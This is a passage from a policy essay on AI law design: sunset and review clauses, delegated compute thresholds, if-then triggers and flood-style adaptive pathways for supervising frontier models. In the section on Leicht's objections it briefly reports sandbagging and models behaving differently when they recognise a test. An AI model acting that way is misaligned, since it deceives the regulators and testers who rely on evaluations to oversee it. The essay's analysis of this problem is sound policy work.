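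Coordination also carries a legal risk. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. The suit mainly threatens voluntary deals between companies, because a company that slows down on its own or to comply with a law has not made a private agreement with its competitors.

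The hardest practical problem may be deciding what the wait covers. Lorica asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. Researchers might use a new model to fix a bug in training software, which helps both safety and capability work. A company could also avoid the wait by releasing several small improvements, none of them "significantly more capable" than the last. Monitoring computing clusters would not reveal this. An inspector would have to see how staff use the model day to day, so a waiting period would depend on evaluators with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic.

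## Sunsets, reviews, delegated updates and triggers

An AI company can rewrite its safety policy within weeks, but a parliament usually needs years to replace a statute. Legislators can partly make up for this delay by writing laws with parts that expire, come up for review or change without another full round of law-making.

| Device | What it does | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | ends a rule on a set date | a new vote, if legislators want to keep the rule |
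| Review clause | makes somebody assess a rule by a set date | legislators have to act on the findings |
| Delegated update | lets officials change part of a rule | the officials have to use their power |
| Trigger | switches a duty on when a condition is met | somebody has to judge whether it is met |
| Adaptive pathway | lists later steps and the signals for starting them | somebody has to watch the signals |

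### Sunset clauses

Most laws stay in force until legislators repeal them. A law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless legislators renew it, so its supporters have to make their case again. Dickinson and Frazier recommend such clauses for any AI statute that legislators insist on passing. Lawmakers would then have to ask whether, for example, an audit duty reduces risk or only produces paperwork.

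The idea is much older than AI. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because Congress would have to debate the army again at least every two years, and the opposition could warn the public if something had gone wrong. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) reviews this history and concludes that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks especially well, because legislators can use what they learn in the early years.

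Temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, in which case a temporary law expires and a permanent one stays in force. Suppose that in five years the House, the Senate and the president each have an independent 50% chance of wanting to keep an AI law. Congress would repeal a permanent law only if all three wanted it gone, so the law would have an 87.5% chance of surviving. It would renew an expiring law only if all three wanted to keep it, so the same law with a sunset clause would have a 12.5% chance. Real votes are not independent, and Congress can override a veto, but a sunset clause would still make the law less likely to survive. Opponents of an AI safety law with a sunset clause can end it by blocking renewal in one chamber.

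Congress has not always used renewal as a chance to learn. When some powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2001 anti-terrorism law, were about to expire, Congress extended them for three months and then renewed most of them in March 2006. Congress let a 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years. The expiry dates in the 2017 tax law mainly made it look cheaper. They reduced its projected ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, and Congress made most of the expiring income-tax cuts permanent in July 2025.

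Gersen admits that legislators may pass temporary laws more easily and then examine them less closely at renewal. Kysar (2011) goes further, arguing that sunsets do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The evidence from American states is more favourable. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, summarises a statistical study in which the most consistent gains came from sunsets on whole agencies, although the size of the gains varied a good deal between states. Sunsets on individual rules helped only where legislators examined each rule seriously and the rule would lapse without a vote, and elsewhere the dates became symbolic. This is a correlation across states, and states that review their agencies seriously may also be better governed in other ways.

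The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes agency sunsets as a bargaining tool, since an agency that might be abolished has to listen to the legislature. Sunsets may therefore work for a reason that has little to do with new evidence. An AI testing institute under a sunset clause would pay close attention to legislators, which is good for accountability but awkward if the institute has to report unwelcome results.

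Some supporters also hope that sunsets will make contested laws easier to pass. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested this on 1,639 American adults. Each person read a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The researchers randomly varied the law's slant (liberal, conservative or neutral) and its sunset (none, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation). Sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to back conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to back liberal ones.

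If legislators react in the same way, a sunset would win few Republican votes for the kind of frontier-model law that only Democratic-led states have passed so far. But legislators may well react differently, because the participants were members of the public answering questions about health policy in autumn 2019. Underhill and Ayres also cite an earlier study of one Congress that suggested bills with sunsets were more likely to pass.

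Temporary law has drawbacks even when renewal works well. Ginsburg et al. list lower-quality drafting and the expense of switching twice. A company that builds a compliance department for a three-year rule may have to dismantle it in year four. A sunset also doesn't shorten the time it takes to make a law. If a law takes two years to make and expires three years after it takes effect, it still requires a five-year planning horizon, far beyond the range of any capability forecast.

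Sunsets in AI laws probably work better if they cover only the parts likely to go out of date. SB 1047 took this approach with its compute threshold, which was to apply only until 2027. The duties and the agency would continue after the number expired. The law would also need to specify what happens if nobody sets a new number in time, because otherwise it might cover no one.

### Reviews, and why they often change nothing

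A review clause is safer for a law's supporters, since the law continues if nobody acts. The EU's AI Act has several. The Commission must assess every year whether to amend the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Act as adopted also calls for a full evaluation by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. If the Commission proposed changes on the 2029 deadline and they took the average 20 months, the new text would be ready in April 2031, ten years after the Commission first proposed the Act.

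The yearly assessment is frequent enough to be useful, but it has already proved a weak route for urgent changes. The first addition to the banned practices, on sexual images made without consent, came through the Omnibus, a suitable bill that happened to be available because lawmakers had opened it to postpone other duties. In an opinion printed in a European Parliament (2026) report, Parliament's legal affairs committee mentioned the yearly assessment and argued that the spread of "nudification" apps had made an explicit ban urgent.

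California's frontier-model law, SB 53, requires a yearly review of a narrower question. The state's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit, and advise the legislature. Its first advice is due by 1 January 2027. The department can't change the definitions itself. If it recommended a new threshold in January 2027 and legislators passed it during that year's session, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. At the current pace, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about tenfold in the meantime.

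Agencies don't always carry out the reviews that laws require. The US Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires federal agencies to review, within ten years, rules that significantly affect many small businesses. *Willful Blindness*, a 2006 law review article by Michael See, describes how agencies neglected this duty. *Reexamining Regulations* (US Government Accountability Office, 2007) examined nine agencies that had carried out or planned more than 1,300 reviews of various kinds since 2001. Reviews most often led to no change, and voluntary reviews led to action more often than legally required ones. Some unchanged rules were presumably fine, but an official who reviews a rule on a schedule has less reason to look for faults than one who already suspects a problem.

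Dickinson and Frazier therefore want the statute to specify in advance who conducts the review, what they measure, and which findings lead to revision or repeal. They warn that a review can otherwise become "mere bureaucratic pageantry".

### Planned adaptation

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, looked for American health, safety and environmental programmes that committed in advance to re-examining their policies from scratch and also organised the gathering of new facts for that re-examination. They found few that did both. Many programmes revise rules after a scandal or a lawsuit, and some collect data that nobody is obliged to use.

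Air-pollution limits are one of the better examples. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its main air-quality standards every five years, with advice from outside scientists. In 1997 the EPA set its first limits for fine particles, which lodge deep in the lungs. Industry disputed the health studies behind them. Congress paid for more research, and the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and car makers fund jointly, had independent scientists reanalyse the data, largely confirming the original results. In 2006 the EPA cut the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre.

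The process worked because money for research arrived well before the next decision and both sides trusted the people checking the data. It was still slow. The American Lung Association had to sue to get the 1997 decision, and the next one took nine years instead of five. The five-year clause was useful partly because campaigners could enforce it in court, so a review clause that nobody can enforce will probably achieve less.

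Aviation has a faster arrangement. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot make rules, so its investigators have little reason to protect existing ones. The aviation regulator makes the rules and must respond to the Board's recommendations within 90 days.

California has some parts of such a system for AI. Developers must report critical safety incidents, and from 2027 the state will publish anonymised yearly summaries, which could inform the Department of Technology's advice. But California has nothing like the 90-day duty to reply. Legislators could require themselves, or an agency, to answer each yearly recommendation in public, which would cost very little.

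### Letting officials change the number

With delegated updates, the legislature doesn't have to make routine changes itself. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold as technology develops, and add benchmarks and other indicators. A change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The process could plausibly take less than a year, compared with an average of 20 months for an EU law.

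The Commission had not used this power to change the threshold by September 2026, although companies, governments and prominent scientists had all complained about it. The Act sets no deadline for a decision, and any decision would draw objections. Raising the threshold would look like a concession to industry, while adding a capability test would lead to disputes about the test.

Officials have acted faster with less formal tools. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for classifying a model as general-purpose. Guidelines need no scrutiny period, but they bind courts much less than the law does. Member states have noticed how much now depends on them. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the views of 21 governments on the Omnibus. Germany wanted updates to Commission guidelines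 to need the approval of the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

The democratic objection to delegation is that voters can remove legislators but not Commission officials. EU law addresses this by reserving the "essential elements" of a law for Parliament and the Council. In the same document, Estonia objected on this ground to letting the Commission further define its own investigative powers and penalties. A compute threshold is a harder case because it determines which companies carry the duties, even though it looks like a technical detail. An official who raised it to 10^28 could leave the chapter with no practical effect without repealing any of it.

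Adler and Walker observe in *Delegation and Time* that most critics of delegation worry about how much power legislators hand over. Adler and Walker also worry about the age of that power, since an agency may use an old grant for purposes that the legislators who gave it never imagined. AI makes that likely within a few years. The AI Act handles this reasonably well, because the Commission's power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it. But automatic renewal makes a careful second look less likely.

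A legislature that does not trust anyone to update the threshold could have it adjust automatically, without a vote or an official decision. Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run, covering any model whose run is within a factor of ten of it. They forecast that this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a much steadier count than under a fixed threshold. Someone would still have to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret, and the rule would still measure training, although much of the progress comes from elsewhere.

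### Triggers

With a trigger, legislators or companies agree on a response before they know when they will need it. The best-known version for AI is in Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Each commitment names a dangerous capability and the protections that must be in place if a model has it, and the developer delays the model if those protections aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer would have to ensure that users could not easily get that help from it.

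Such a commitment avoids the argument about dates. Somebody who expects dangerous models next year and somebody who expects them in 2045 can sign the same text, because the sceptic thinks it will have no effect for a long time. The early company safety frameworks followed this pattern. Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment shows how weak such a commitment is when the same company sets the condition, judges whether it has been met and can rewrite it.

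Dickinson and Frazier propose a legal version, which they call a sunrise clause, under which a duty starts only once a condition is met, such as the enforcing agency having the expertise to check compliance. The Commission proposed something similar in November 2025. Duties for high-risk AI would have begun after the Commission decided that adequate support, such as standards and guidelines, was available. Companies would have had six months from that decision for uses such as hiring, and twelve for AI in regulated products. If no decision came, the duties would have started anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

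Parliament and the Council both removed the trigger and made the backstop dates fixed. The two lead negotiators in Parliament's committees, Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, cited legal certainty and predictability as their reason. The committees agreed by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

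Estonia and Ireland wanted dates that companies could plan around. Germany supported the proposal's direction in principle but thought it would add complexity and prolong uncertainty. If the trigger stayed, Germany wanted the criteria written down, and it wanted member states to have more say in whether the support was adequate because their authorities would enforce the rules. Austria would have kept the original start date and postponed only the fines, so that inspectors could advise companies and ask for corrections in the meantime. That would have produced evidence about the duties a year or more earlier, though only in countries that had inspectors.

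Some companies also disliked the trigger. The European Outdoor Group reports that FESI, the sporting-goods federation, had asked for the trigger to be removed and welcomed its removal.

Lawmakers gave up less than it may seem by dropping the trigger, because the backstop meant it could only have brought the duties forward. To start the hiring rules early, the Commission would have had to decide before June 2027 that the support was adequate, which is doubtful given the slow progress on standards. The fixed dates do not solve the underlying problem. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* (2026), notes that companies still depend on unfinished measures.

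The backstop was the most valuable part of the design. Experts from AI companies help write the standards, and if the sunrise clause had no final date, a company that wanted to avoid the duties would have a reason to delay that work.

### Leicht's objections to conditional laws

Leicht thinks that conditional AI laws are elegant in theory but do badly in practice. His first objection is that a vague condition, such as "when an expert panel finds the risk serious", leaves companies unable to plan, while a precise one, such as a score on a named test, can be manipulated. Developers could train a model towards the test, or they could make a capable model perform badly to escape the rule, which researchers call sandbagging. His second objection is that legislators want to show voters they have dealt with a worry, and a law that does nothing until some future date gives them little to show.

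The EU's experience supports the first objection. Germany asked who judges adequacy and by what criteria, as Leicht would have predicted. Nvidia's case also supports the objection, but there the limit was precise and published, and the company redesigned its chips to fit under it.

Some of the damage is avoidable. Companies advertise their models' abilities to customers, so a regulator could compare the official test result with those claims and investigate a large gap. It could also use signals that are hard to fake, such as revenue, or that outsiders produce, such as incident reports. These measures help less if the model itself behaves differently when it recognises a test, as Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly do. There is no dependable solution to that problem yet, so a test score should not be the only condition in a law.

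Conditional laws can last. Since 1970 the United States has paid extra weeks of unemployment benefit when joblessness in a state is high and rising. Usually, the share of insured workers claiming benefits must reach 5% and be at least 20% above its level in the same period of the previous two years. After the 2008 crisis, unemployment stayed high but stopped rising, so the second condition would have ended the payments while people still needed them. In December 2010 Congress let states compare with the previous three years instead. An AI trigger that compared progress with the previous year's would have the same fault, because rapid progress would soon become the baseline.

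That programme has lasted more than fifty years without bringing anyone much public recognition, which fits Leicht's concession that conditional rules suit subjects the public hardly follows. AI is no longer such a subject. Legislators could answer the political objection by putting an immediate duty, such as compulsory incident reporting, in the same law. They could take credit for that now, and the stricter duty would apply once its condition was met. Leicht would probably reply that incident reports will not impress voters who fear losing their jobs, and he may be right. He asks for cleverer designs but does not offer one.

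### Adaptive pathways

Flood planners have a method that uses signals differently, set out in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013). Planners list the possible measures and work out the conditions under which each would stop working, called its tipping point. They then estimate when those conditions might arrive in different futures, which gives each measure a range of "sell-by dates". Finally, they draw a map, like a metro map, of which measures can follow which, and choose the signals that will prompt them to switch.

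The Thames Estuary plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012, is an early example of the same thinking. The Thames Barrier has protected London from storm surges since the early 1980s. Planners expected the sea to rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100 but could not rule out 2.7 metres. They chose to maintain and gradually raise the existing defences rather than commit straight away to a defence for the worst case, and they left larger options, such as a new barrier downstream, open for later in the century.

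The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and reviews the plan regularly. Its 2023 update brought forward the date for raising defences upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050, which did not require a new plan.

The signal has to come early enough to leave time to build. Suppose the present defences can cope with another 60 centimetres of sea-level rise, the sea rises one centimetre a year, and a new barrier takes 30 years to plan and build. Work has to start when the sea has risen 30 centimetres, even though the old defences will still look adequate.

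An AI pathway could follow the same logic. The one below covers supervision of the most capable models, and its signals and times are illustrative judgements.

| Step | Signal to prepare the next step | Time to prepare it, if the legal power exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies publish safety frameworks and report incidents | outsiders find a serious ability that a company's report missed | 6 to 12 months, to hire testers |
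| 2. Outside testers examine models before release | models complete hacking tasks a tenth as long as the level judged too dangerous | about 12 months, to set up an approval office |
| 3. A regulator approves each release | AI makes a company's own research twice as fast | about 12 months, to place inspectors inside companies |
| 4. Inspectors supervise models that only staff use | a serious incident despite supervision | unknown |

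METR estimated in November that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before, so the signal for the last step may have appeared while most countries are still on the first one. A pathway therefore has to let a government skip steps, as flood planners can when the sea rises faster than expected.

The condition about legal powers matters most. Suppose a government requires approval to release any model that can complete 100-hour hacking tasks, and the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. The government has to start preparing when models reach the following task lengths.

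| Time needed to bring approval into force | Task length at which to start |
|---|---|
| 6 months | about 31 hours |
| 12 months | about 10 hours |
| 24 months | about 1 hour |
| 38 months, as long as the AI Act took to pass | about 4 minutes |

Nobody would have started drafting a licensing law because a model could do four-minute tasks. A pathway for AI is therefore realistic only if the legislature passes the powers for the later steps in advance and leaves them unused, so that only hiring and preparation remain. The best models could do general software tasks of more than ten hours by around February 2026, and can now do tasks of about a working week. If their hacking skills are similar, a government that needs 12 months to respond is already late.

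Leicht's objections also apply to unused powers, but less strongly. In this design the signal only prompts officials to prepare, and ministers still decide whether to take the step. A company gains less by manipulating a test that leads to hiring than one that stops its product, and a minister who takes the step can claim the credit. False alarms cost some salaries. But a minister can also refuse to act, which an automatic trigger would prevent.

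This method is much harder to apply to AI than to the Thames. Measuring the tide does not change it, whereas testing AI may change the behaviour being tested. Tide gauges also keep working when the water is high, but METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A government that adopts a pathway has to keep paying for new and harder tests, even in years when no signal appears and the money looks wasted.
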